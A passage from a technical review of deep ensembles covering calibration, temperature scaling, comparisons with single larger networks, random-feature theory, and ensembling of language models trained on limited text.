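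Other kinds of augmentation can help. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020), Stickland and Murray gave each ensemble member a different augmentation and mixed in some unaltered images. They report better accuracy and calibration on ordinary and shifted data.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

Temperature scaling each network seems a natural way to prepare it for an ensemble. But it removes the overconfidence that averaging would otherwise have offset. Rahaman and Thiery demonstrated this with residual networks trained without mixup on all of CIFAR-100:

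| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.170 | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Individual networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.070 | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Applying temperature scaling to the networks before averaging them improved every network but made their average worse on all three measures of the probabilities. The average of the unscaled networks was better calibrated than those networks individually, but it was probably still somewhat underconfident, because the best temperature after averaging was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments.

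Temperature scaling after averaging helped more when training data were scarce. The next table shows results for ensembles of 30 mixup networks. The training set sizes include the images held out to fit the temperature. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and the eye photographs come from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina.

| Data and number of images | ECE: single | Average | Average, then scaled | NLL: single | Average | Average, then scaled |
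|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 1.037 | 0.961 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% | 2.180 | 1.911 | 1.787 |
| Eye photographs, 5,000 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 0.657 | 0.641 | 0.637 |
| Imagenette, 1,000 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% | 0.796 | 0.753 | 0.638 |
| MNIST, 500 | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.306 |

Averaging improved the NLL but worsened the ECE on all five datasets, and temperature scaling afterwards improved both metrics. Some of these corrections were imprecise. On CIFAR-10, for example, Rahaman and Thiery fitted the temperature on 50 images and got an ECE of 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across validation sets.

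Larger ensembles were worse calibrated on CIFAR-10. The ECE without scaling rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for 15, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Going from one network to four produced about three quarters of each change, roughly as expected from the 1/M law if both changes come from the variance of the predictions.

Scaling the members before averaging also works if their shared temperature is chosen to calibrate the averaged prediction. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises each network's confidence to 0.941, which is too high for a network that is right 80% of the time, but their average is perfectly calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery found that this approach performed about as well as scaling after averaging, which is slightly simpler.

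Rahaman and Thiery also tested the 1,000-image CIFAR-10 ensemble on images with Gaussian noise. Averaging raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%, and temperature scaling afterwards reduced it to 1.7%. Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling members before averaging works better under shift, but most networks are overconfident on shifted inputs, whereas Rahaman and Thiery's heavily regularised ensemble was still underconfident on the noisy images. Even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, confidence rose relative to accuracy as the images became less similar to the training images, so no single temperature suits them all.

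Rahaman and Thiery suggest that underconfident averages may also explain why cold posteriors often predict better. The experiments of Izmailov and colleagues only partly support this. Their averages on CIFAR-10 were underconfident, but cooling did not help without data augmentation.

### How large the effect is for stronger networks

Wu and Gales compared averaging before temperature scaling with averaging after it. They trained ensembles of ten networks on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images for each of four architectures, from the small, early LeNet to a modern Wide ResNet. They chose temperatures that minimised the ECE on 5,000 validation images.

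| Architecture | Accuracy | ECE: no scaling | Scaled before averaging | Scaled after averaging | NLL: no scaling | Scaled after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.974 | 1.929 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.670 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.623 | 0.612 |

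Apart from LeNet, these ensembles were fairly well calibrated without any correction, and the order of scaling made little difference. But when Wu and Gales set the members to the temperature that calibrated them best, the average was underconfident for every architecture they plotted. The best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than for its members.

For DenseNet-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE but worsened the NLL. This is a reason to fit the temperature by minimising the NLL, a proper scoring rule, rather than the ECE.

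Wu and Gales also tried six temperatures, one for each range of confidence. For DenseNet-100 and the Wide ResNet, this gave a lower ECE (1.3% and 1.2%) than a single temperature, but for the other two it gave a slightly higher one. A single temperature also adjusts low confidence in the same way whether it comes from ambiguous inputs or from disagreement among members. *JUCAL* addresses this by calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty jointly.

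The same problem can recur when ensembles are themselves averaged. Wu and Gales calibrated an ensemble for each of four architectures and then took a weighted average of the ensembles. The result was slightly underconfident, and another round of temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 2.2% to 1.2%.

### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

If overconfident members can form a better ensemble, it may help to tune other training choices for the ensemble too. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, published in November 2025. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10 images, chemical compounds represented as graphs, news articles and a table of forest measurements. The ensembles had four members for the first two and eight for the others.

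They first tuned weight decay, either for the average single network or for the whole ensemble. The ensemble did best with less weight decay on three of the four tasks, but the benefits were small:

| Task | Error: tuned for one network | Tuned for the ensemble | NLL: tuned for one | For the ensemble | ECE: tuned for one | For the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.09% | 4.12% | 0.129 | 0.127 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
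| Graphs | 19.22% | 18.47% | 0.443 | 0.435 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Forest table | 3.31% | 3.16% | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| News | 7.55% | 7.55% | 0.232 | 0.232 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Averaging did not worsen calibration in this experiment. It helped most when the members were very overconfident. It reduced the ECE on images from 5.8% to 1.8% with no weight decay, and from 1.2% to 0.9% with weight decay tuned for a single network.

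For temperature scaling, Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared fitting a separate temperature for each member with fitting one shared temperature to the averaged prediction. The table gives the ensemble's ECE when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

| Task | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Graphs | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
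| Forest table | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| News | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Calibrating the members separately made the ensemble worse on three tasks. The shared temperature did at least as well as separate calibration on every task, but it was clearly better than no scaling only on images, and it made the graph ensemble worse.

Too little validation data may explain part of that harm. The graph dataset has only 3,288 training examples, so a 5% validation set contains about 164 graphs. With a 1% validation set, or about 33 graphs, the shared temperature raised the ECE from 3.4% to 8.4%. A small validation set can also harm an image ensemble. Fitting the shared temperature on 50 CIFAR-10 images raised the average NLL from 0.129 to 0.544, while 500 images were enough to reduce the ECE without worsening the NLL. But holding out more data leaves less for training. Holding out 20% instead of 1% raised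 the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 4.7%.

Early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving, gave the most consistent benefit. Fredsgaard and Schmidt either stopped each network at its own best point or stopped all of them when the ensemble's NLL stopped improving. The second rule led to longer training and lower ensemble error and NLL on all four tasks, though it generally worsened the individual networks' NLL and calibration. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further improvement. Monitoring the ensemble takes little extra computation when the networks train side by side, whereas tuning weight decay this way requires training a whole ensemble for each value tried.

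Joint tuning requires validation data that no member has learned from, which is harder to ensure when members share weights. Fredsgaard and Schmidt gave BatchEnsemble members different validation sets and found signs that information leaked between them when the members' scaling vectors started close to 1. Starting the vectors at random values of 1 and −1 largely prevented this. With a common validation set, these starting values also increased the members' disagreement from 0.007 to 0.106 and reduced the ECE from 5.8% to 2.0%. Starting values may therefore explain some of the conflicting results on BatchEnsemble.

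### Buckling columns and cracks

Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, found little benefit from temperature scaling. They used seven datasets of computer simulations. In six, a network predicts whether a column is stable under compression or in which direction it buckles. In the seventh, it predicts which pixels a crack will damage in a material sample.

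Averaging ten networks reduced both the error and the ECE on all seven datasets. Temperature scaling had inconsistent effects, whether applied to single networks, to members before averaging or to the ensemble afterwards. On the crack data, it modestly increased the ECE of single networks, and scaling members before averaging made the ensemble's calibration much worse.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is responsible, because only 2.9% of the pixels show damage. The training objective is another possible cause. They trained the crack networks to maximise the overlap between predicted and actual damage rather than to minimise the NLL, so the outputs need not behave like probabilities. A lack of validation data is less likely, because they held out 1,000 samples of 4,096 pixels each.

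They also suggest that extra labelled data may be more useful for training than for fitting a temperature. On the three column-stability datasets, the ensembles' error and ECE both fell as the training set grew from 200 to 10,000 examples.

### What to check first

Before correcting an ensemble, a practitioner should check whether it is overconfident or underconfident by subtracting its accuracy from its average confidence on held-out data. If the result is negative, the ensemble is underconfident overall, and adding members will probably make this worse. An ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed that of its members, so if theirs is already below the ensemble's accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident.

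Averaging is likely to produce underconfident predictions if the members were trained on soft labels or have already been calibrated individually. Underconfidence can also occur without either condition, as in the El Niño forecasts of *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, where temperature scaling after averaging corrected it. The safest correction is to fit a single temperature on at least several hundred examples, minimising the NLL of the averaged prediction. The graph and crack results are reasons to test this correction on separate data before adopting it.

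An ensemble can also be underconfident on texts from one source and overconfident on texts from another. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) fitted a temperature to the average of several calibrated text classifiers. The best temperature was below 1 on texts from the original source, which raises confidence, and above 1 on texts from another source, which lowers it. Using the original source's temperature on the new texts would therefore have made the ensemble more overconfident.

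## Comparisons with one larger network

An ensemble of separately trained networks costs several times as much as one of its members. If it predicts better than that member, the extra resources helped, but one larger network might have used them just as well. A fair comparison has to hold something equal, and researchers have used three rules:

- **Equal parameters.** The single network has as many weights as all the members together. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so one network matches sixteen thinner ones when it is four times as wide.
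- **Equal computation.** Both need the same number of arithmetic operations per prediction, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A network that reads images at a higher resolution needs more operations but no more weights, so this rule can favour a different model from the one that equal parameters favour.
- **Equal ordinary performance.** The single network does about as well on ordinary test data, whatever it costs. The comparison then shows whether the two differ in some other way, for example on shifted inputs.

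### Equal parameters

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, split a fixed number of weights among 1, 2, 4, 8 or more networks. A standard WideResNet with 36.8 million weights classified 80.6% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, reached 82.5% with the same total number of weights. Splitting also helped VGG networks and a transformer that translates German into English, often even when the total was several times smaller than the standard network's. One network was best only at the smallest totals.

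The advantage appeared at the same budgets for NLL at the best temperature, so overconfidence alone does not explain it. The best number of networks for NLL was usually the same as for accuracy or slightly higher.

Widening a network and adding members to an ensemble both bring diminishing returns. A very wide network gains little from more width, and averaging cannot remove the errors that very narrow networks share. The best use of a large budget is therefore several networks of medium width.

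Without regularisation, the best split contained more and smaller networks. Tuning the learning rate and regularisation for each size mostly improved the large networks, so the best split shifted towards fewer, larger ones. A poorly tuned large network can therefore exaggerate the benefit of an ensemble. But splitting still outperformed a single network after a more careful search, even though Chirkova and colleagues tuned the settings for single networks rather than ensembles, which should have favoured the single network.

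In their follow-up study, Lobacheva and colleagues found that comparing networks of different sizes without temperature scaling can give misleading results. As they widened a VGG network on CIFAR-100, its NLL without scaling fell, rose and fell again, but its NLL at the best temperature fell steadily. The best temperature rose with network size, so larger networks were more overconfident, even when averaged in large ensembles. Using six trained networks of each size, the researchers could usually predict the best way to split a fixed parameter budget among networks, or a neighboring split with almost the same NLL.

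### Equal computation

*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared the accuracy and computation of ensembles with those of single networks. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of eight narrow residual networks reached about 95% accuracy with 80 million operations per image, while one network four times as wide needed 150 million for the same accuracy. The ImageNet experiments used EfficientNets, which increase in width, depth and image resolution from B0 to B7. An ensemble of two B3 networks was more accurate than one B4 and used less computation, but ensembles of B0 networks were much less efficient than one B1.

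They also searched for ensembles of different architectures, expecting more diversity to help. Copies of the best single architecture worked better.

Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to the largest EfficientNets in *Wisdom of Committees* and also compared training compute, measured in days on Google's TPU chips.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Billion FLOPs per image | Training, TPU-days |
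|---|---|---|---|
| One B5 | 83.3% | 10.3 | 48 |
| One B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 | 128 |
| One B3 and two B4 | 83.6% | 10.6 | 88 |
| One B7 | 84.1% | 37 | 160 |
| Two B5 | 84.1% | 20.5 | 96 |
| Three B5 | 84.3% | 30.8 | 144 |

Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 with 45% less computation per image and 40% less training. But ensembles of small MobileNets needed more computation than a single MobileNet of similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the error in large networks comes from variance, which averaging reduces, while most of the error in small networks is shared by all copies.

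B7 is easy to beat, however, because it needs 3.6 times the computation of B5 to gain 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Other uses of that computation have a good chance of doing better, even with a single network. Wang and colleagues ran a single B6 at its usual resolution and, when its confidence was low, ran it again at a higher one. This matched B7's accuracy with an average of 22.8 billion operations, only slightly more than two B5 networks need.

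These ImageNet and CIFAR-10 comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration. Wang and colleagues found that the networks they examined were slightly underconfident, which they attribute to label smoothing, so averaging the networks' probabilities might well have made calibration worse. Chirkova and colleagues' measurements of temperature-scaled NLL are the best evidence on the quality of the probabilities when an ensemble and a single network use equal resources.

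### Training and running several networks

Ensemble members do not need to exchange anything during training, so a team can train them on separate machines or at different times, and add another later if the ensemble is not good enough. With enough processors, the members can also run simultaneously, so the ensemble takes about as long as its slowest member to produce an answer. A team can also spread a large network over several processors, but those processors have to exchange intermediate results.

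An ensemble can also save computation on easy inputs by working as a cascade, in which one network runs first and the next runs only if the confidence is below a threshold. Wang and colleagues built a cascade of one B3 followed by up to three B5 networks. About 67% of the images needed only the B3, and 5.5% needed all four networks. The cascade classified 84.2% of images correctly with an average of 6.9 billion operations, compared with 84.1% and 37 billion for B7. When images were processed one at a time, the average latency was 23 milliseconds for the cascade and 127 for B7.

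In the worst case, a cascade can require more computation than a single network. The cascade that matched B6 needed up to 25.9 billion operations, compared with 19.1 billion for B6. Choosing other networks for the cascade reduced the maximum to 15.0 billion without lowering accuracy.

A cascade loses some of the benefit of an ensemble because images that stop at the first network get no averaging. It also relies on that network's confidence to decide when to stop. If the thresholds are set on ordinary images and the network is overconfident on blurred ones, the cascade will stop too early on the images that would gain most from more members.

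### Equal ordinary performance

Even if an ensemble takes less compute than a larger network, the two might make much the same predictions. Abe and colleagues tested whether they do in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks with 78 architectures. They also formed ensembles of four or five networks, using five copies each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures.

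Most of the shifted inputs were natural photographs. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are newer test sets whose makers repeated the original collection procedures, but networks do worse on them. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes pictures from ImageNet.

**Does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs?** Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

$$U(p)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2$$

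which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. An ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the sum of its members' average uncertainty and their disagreement:

$$U(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Var}(p_k)$$

For example, if three members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their average uncertainty is 0.36 and their variance, summed over both classes, is 0.12. The averaged prediction of 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.48.

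An ensemble's members disagree more on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones. If this happens because the shifted inputs are unfamiliar, members should disagree more on them even when their average uncertainty is the same as on ordinary inputs. Abe and colleagues found almost no such difference. The difference was about 1% for five WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and for five AlexNets on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. In most other cases it was a few per cent or not statistically significant. The exceptions mostly involved artificial corruptions, such as the strongest Gaussian noise for one DenseNet.

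Disagreement therefore rises under natural shift mainly because the individual members become less certain. Averaging still helps because the ensemble remains less confident than its members. But this dependence on the members' own uncertainty is a reason not to treat disagreement as a separate signal that an input is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous.

Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles and larger networks improve on the same inputs. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The two had almost equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%) and on CIFAR-10.1 (86.10% and 86.26%). Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, the researchers calculated how much each model improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The ensemble's improvements and the wider network's had a correlation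 of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the two tended to improve on the same images.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same network's score. On an image where that network is badly wrong, almost any other model will do better. Abe and colleagues therefore ran control comparisons, replacing either the ensemble with another similarly performing single network or the wide network with another similarly performing ensemble. They found no statistically significant difference in the pattern of improvements. The ensemble thus resembled the wide network about as closely as another single network did, a more modest result than the correlation of 0.81 suggests.

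**Do ensembles hold up better under shift?** Earlier researchers plotted single networks' accuracy on a shifted test set against their accuracy on ordinary images. The networks lay close to a line, which showed that ordinary accuracy largely determines shifted accuracy. A model above that line is more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts, a property called effective robustness.

For each metric, the same straight line related performance on ImageNet to performance on ImageNetV2 for both single networks and ensembles. Across 93 single networks and 274 ensembles, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in error rate and 98.9% of the variation in NLL and in Brier score. Ensembles that mixed architectures also followed it, as did the few Monte Carlo dropout models and similar single-network methods tested. On strongly corrupted images, some single networks deviated from the line, but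 the results for ensembles and single networks still overlapped heavily.

The fits for CIFAR-10 were looser. Abe and colleagues report identical statistics for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so at least one set must be wrong.

The evidence on calibration is much weaker. With a squared version of the ECE, a line predicting ImageNetV2 scores from ImageNet scores explained only 11% of the variation. The ordinary ECE showed no clear trend, and ensembles were somewhat better calibrated on CIFAR-10.1 than their ECE on ordinary images would suggest. An ensemble and a single network that perform equally well on ordinary images are therefore likely to have similar accuracy, NLL and Brier scores under natural shift, but their calibration may differ.

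### The conflict with the double-width experiment

In the double-width experiment of Ovadia and colleagues, wider networks did no better on clearly corrupted images. This seems to conflict with the idea that a larger network can replace an ensemble.

The accuracy results may conflict because the studies matched the single network to the ensemble in different ways. The wide networks had a different number of weights from the ensemble and were not chosen to match its ordinary accuracy. If doubling the width improved ordinary accuracy only a little, the line would predict only a small improvement under shift as well. Abe and colleagues chose a single network that already performed as well as the ensemble, but they did not match the ensemble's size. If that network is four times as wide as a ResNet-18, as later researchers describe it, it has about four times as many weights as the whole ensemble.

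The explanation is less convincing for calibration. The 2019 ensemble had its largest advantage in ECE under severe corruption, where Abe and colleagues found no reliable linear trend. Lobacheva and colleagues found that widening a network can raise its accuracy while making it more overconfident. Averaging lowers confidence, so a larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy on badly corrupted images and still be worse calibrated. Testing this would require matching the two on accuracy and ECE on ordinary images, then comparing their ECE as the corruption increases.

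### When an ensemble equals one wide model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, first posted in October 2024, studied a simpler model in which ensembles and larger models nearly coincide. A random-feature model calculates D fixed, randomly chosen functions of the input, called features, and learns only how to weight them:

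$$h(x)=\frac{\theta_1 f(x;\omega_1)+\dots+\theta_D f(x;\omega_D)}{\sqrt D}$$

Here f(x; ω_i) is the i-th feature. Each ω_i is drawn at random and then fixed, so training adjusts only the weights θ_i. A network with one hidden layer is a model of this kind if its hidden-layer weights stay at their random starting values. Training minimises the squared error on N examples plus a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared θ_i, which works like weight decay. If D is larger than N, the model is overparameterised and many choices of θ fit the training data exactly. With λ = 0, gradient descent started at θ = 0 finds the one with the smallest norm.

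The main theorem concerns models without a ridge penalty. It states that an average of infinitely many models, each with the same finite D > N, gives the same prediction at every input as one model with infinitely many features. The proof has three steps:

1. As D grows, sums over the features approach expected values. Let k(x, x′) be the expected product of a feature's values at x and x′. The infinitely wide model then predicts k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, where K contains k for every pair of training inputs, k(x) compares the new input with each training input, and y contains the training answers.
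2. At a new input, each feature's value is the sum of a part that is a linear function of its values at the training inputs and a remainder uncorrelated with those values. The linear part contributes exactly k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y to the prediction, whichever features one draws.
3. The finite models therefore differ from the infinitely wide one only through the remainders. If their contribution averages to zero over all random draws, the infinite ensemble equals the infinitely wide model.

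The last step works for Gaussian features, whose remainders are independent of the training values. Dern and colleagues state that it also works for features that are uncorrelated but dependent, as in real networks. A small example shows that this cannot be exactly true in general. Let ω be 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the feature be ω to the power x, and let the only training example be x = 1 with answer 1. A model with two features predicts

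$$h(3)=\frac{\omega_1^4+\omega_2^4}{\omega_1^2+\omega_2^2}$$

Each model predicts 1 if both draws are 1, 4 if both are 2, and 3.4 if they differ. The infinite ensemble predicts the average of these ratios, 2.95, while the infinitely wide model predicts the ratio of the averages, 8.5/2.5 = 3.4. With ten features per model, the ensemble predicts 3.34, which reduces the gap from 0.45 to 0.06. The theorem is exact for Gaussian features and, in this example, a good approximation once the members have many more features than there are training examples. In a test by Dern and colleagues with six training examples and a common type of network feature, the average of 10,000 models looked the same as the infinitely wide model.

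With a finite number of Gaussian features and no ridge penalty, the variance of a model's predictions is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of features and N is the number of training examples. Averaging M models divides this variance by M, but a single model with all MD features has a variance proportional to 1/(MD − N − 1), which is always smaller. With 100 training examples and five models of 200 features each, the ensemble's variance is 1.8 times that of the single model. With 2,000 features each, it is only 4% higher.

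This may also explain the resemblance that Abe and colleagues found. If the members' average prediction matches that of an infinitely wide model, their variance is their expected squared distance from that model's prediction. Disagreement then measures how much predictions would change with more capacity, and that change need not be largest on unfamiliar inputs.

A ridge penalty breaks the equality, but Dern and colleagues proved, under a further mild assumption, that the difference grows at most in proportion to λ. Real networks depart from the theory more seriously, because they learn their features instead of keeping random ones and may use strong regularisation. Ensembles of classifiers also average probabilities after a softmax, which is not linear. Dern and colleagues tested small neural networks on California house prices, with 12,000 training examples. Ensembles of networks with three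 layers of 256 units had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that dividing a fixed number of random features among more models raises the expected error when the ridge penalty is tuned, so a single model is always best. The sixteen thin networks on CIFAR-100, however, did better than one larger network. A well-chosen ridge penalty already controls the variance that averaging would reduce, which suggests that tuning should favour fewer, larger networks. Tuning the image networks did shift the best split in that direction, but a single network still wasn't best, perhaps because networks that learn their features benefit from learning several different sets of them.

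## Experiments on language models

A language model is a classifier over tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Given the preceding text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the average NLL per token, so a loss of 3.43 means the correct token typically gets a probability of about 3%.

Ensembles become attractive for language models when text runs out before computing power does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that pretraining computation grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. The paper studies how best to use unlimited computation on a fixed amount of text.

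### One larger network or more members

Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens of web text and trained on them repeatedly. With the usual amount of weight decay, too many passes or too many parameters made the loss on held-out text worse, and the best they could reach was about 3.75. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes separately for networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily with the number of parameters N, in billions:

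$$L(N)\approx 3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

If the curve holds, even an infinitely large network would only reach 3.43.

Each ensemble averaged the logits of networks with 300 million parameters, trained with different starting weights and data orders. The part of the loss that averaging can remove fell roughly as 1/M, where M is the number of networks in the ensemble.

| What grows without limit | Extrapolated loss |
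|---|---|
| The size of one network | 3.43 |
| The number of 300-million-parameter members, tuned as single networks | 3.34 |
| The number of 300-million-parameter members, tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number of members and their size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of just three networks, with 900 million parameters in total, had a loss below 3.43, while by the fitted curve a single network of that size would have a loss of about 3.49. But the members must not be too small, because even an unlimited ensemble of 150-million-parameter networks would stay above 3.43.

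The limits are less certain than the comparison at three ensemble members. Repeating the single-network experiments with other random seeds changed the limit of 3.43 by at most 0.02, but the limit of 3.17 comes from fitting a curve to other extrapolated limits. Kim and colleagues advise treating all the limits as rough estimates. Their 1.4-billion-parameter network also had only 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter one had 24, so a large network with more layers might have done somewhat better.

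### Why the best members are overfitted

The best members for a large ensemble trained for twice as many passes as the best single network, with half the weight decay. One such member had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single network of the same size. The 1/M law shows why it can still be the better choice:

| Members | Tuned as single networks | Tuned for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
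| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| No limit | 3.34 | 3.27 |

The values for two, three and eight members were calculated from the law. The measured loss of eight members tuned for the ensemble was 3.32, close to the calculated value.

Longer training with less weight decay lowers the error the members share, from 3.34 to 3.27, but raises the part that averaging can remove, from 0.23 to 0.44. In this calculation, ensembles of these overfitted members start to have lower error than ensembles of the others at about three members. Kim and colleagues suggest that the members also learn different useful features of the text, so their average uses more of these features than any one network does.

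Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, observed the same effect during training. They used no weight decay, so the loss of their standard network fell for roughly 9 to 14 passes over the training text, depending on its size, and then rose. The part of the loss that averaging removes grew about tenfold by the fortieth pass, so larger ensembles did best with longer training. According to the fitted curve, the best number of passes is about 45% higher for an ensemble of four than for a single network.

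They also derived this behaviour for random-feature models with as many features as training examples. As training continues, the error shared by all ensemble members stays bounded, while the variance between members grows with the square root of training time. Stopping early limits this variance but also prevents the network from learning what it still could.

### A test of the wide-model theorem

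The limits of 3.34 and 3.43 seem to contradict the theorem of Dern and colleagues, in which an ensemble of infinitely many random-feature models is equivalent to one infinitely wide model. The theorem also implies that the ensemble's limit is the same for every member size, provided each member has more features than there are training examples. But the language-model ensembles had a lower limit when their members were larger, so comparing the ensembles with each other is enough to show that they don't behave like the models in the theorem.

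Data order provides another test. Without a penalty on the weights, a random-feature model trained to convergence from zero reaches the same solution regardless of data order. Ensemble members with the same features and different data orders would therefore be identical, and averaging them would not help. But when Kim and colleagues varied only the data order, they got most of the benefit of ensembling, and more than when they varied only the starting weights.

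The experiments don't refute the theorem, because its assumptions fail for these networks, which learn their features, train with heavy weight decay and stop well before convergence. Even with random-feature models, ensembles can do better outside the theorem's range. In simulations by Yang and colleagues that started with half as many features as examples, adding members eventually beat widening the model until it had as many features as examples.

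### When several networks are worth training

Yang and colleagues also compared ensembles with larger language models on 100 million tokens. An ensemble of four networks had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than one wider or deeper network with the same total number of parameters. The networks were trained without weight decay, which weakens the comparison because large networks need it most. The training budgets were also only nominally equal. Both were counted as 40 passes over the data, but larger networks reached their best loss in fewer passes than ensembles did, so the single network benefited less from its budget.

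With few passes, it is better to train one network. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and compared several ways to spend a total of four passes:

| Use of four passes | Loss |
|---|---|
| Four networks, one pass each | 3.687 |
| Two networks, two passes each | 3.501 |
| One network | 3.365 |
| One network, averaging four copies saved during the last pass | 3.326 |

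A network still has much to learn from the text after one or two passes, and averaging cannot replace that learning. Averaging is more useful once further passes no longer help. Mandal and colleagues reached 3.048 with 256 passes in total by training eight networks for 32 passes each and averaging their probabilities.

The researchers got a still lower loss, 3.003, from 128 copies saved during only two long runs. This is surprising because members from one run in the image experiments usually differed too little to match separate networks. But most copies here also learned from the predictions of the copy before them, and without this the loss was 3.028. The researchers also fitted the averaging weights on held-out text. The larger number of members doesn't fully explain the result, because eight selected copies matched the eight separate networks after only about 67 passes in total.

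These results apply when training text is scarce. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from fitted curves that the saving in data will persist beyond that. Confirming this would require training at the larger scale.

### Accuracy and calibration

The lower loss also led to more correct answers when Kim and colleagues tested their networks on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics. An ensemble of five networks with 300 million parameters each averaged 63.0%, compared with 60.7% for one well-regularised network with 1.4 billion. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter networks averaged 64.4%. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Kim and colleagues also report a gain of 9% over the best model with the usual weight decay, but part of this comes from regularisation rather than averaging.

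Ensembles also helped in continued pretraining. After Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, a single network averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single network trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

Averaging the eight networks' weights, as in a model soup, did slightly better still, at 41.3%. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of networks trained from scratch, which share no starting point, accuracy was close to chance.

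All three studies of language models trained on scarce text report losses and two report accuracy, but none reports the ECE or the loss at the best temperature. A lower loss can come with a higher ECE. The individual members tuned for the ensemble are probably overconfident, and temperature scaling might lower their loss of 3.71 somewhat without any averaging. Overconfidence would be a less natural explanation for the gains in accuracy.

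### Distilling the ensemble into one network

An ensemble of eight networks requires eight forward passes for every token it generates. Distillation avoids this by training a single network to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues used eight networks, each with 300 million parameters, to generate new text. They then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of 90% generated text and 10% real text.

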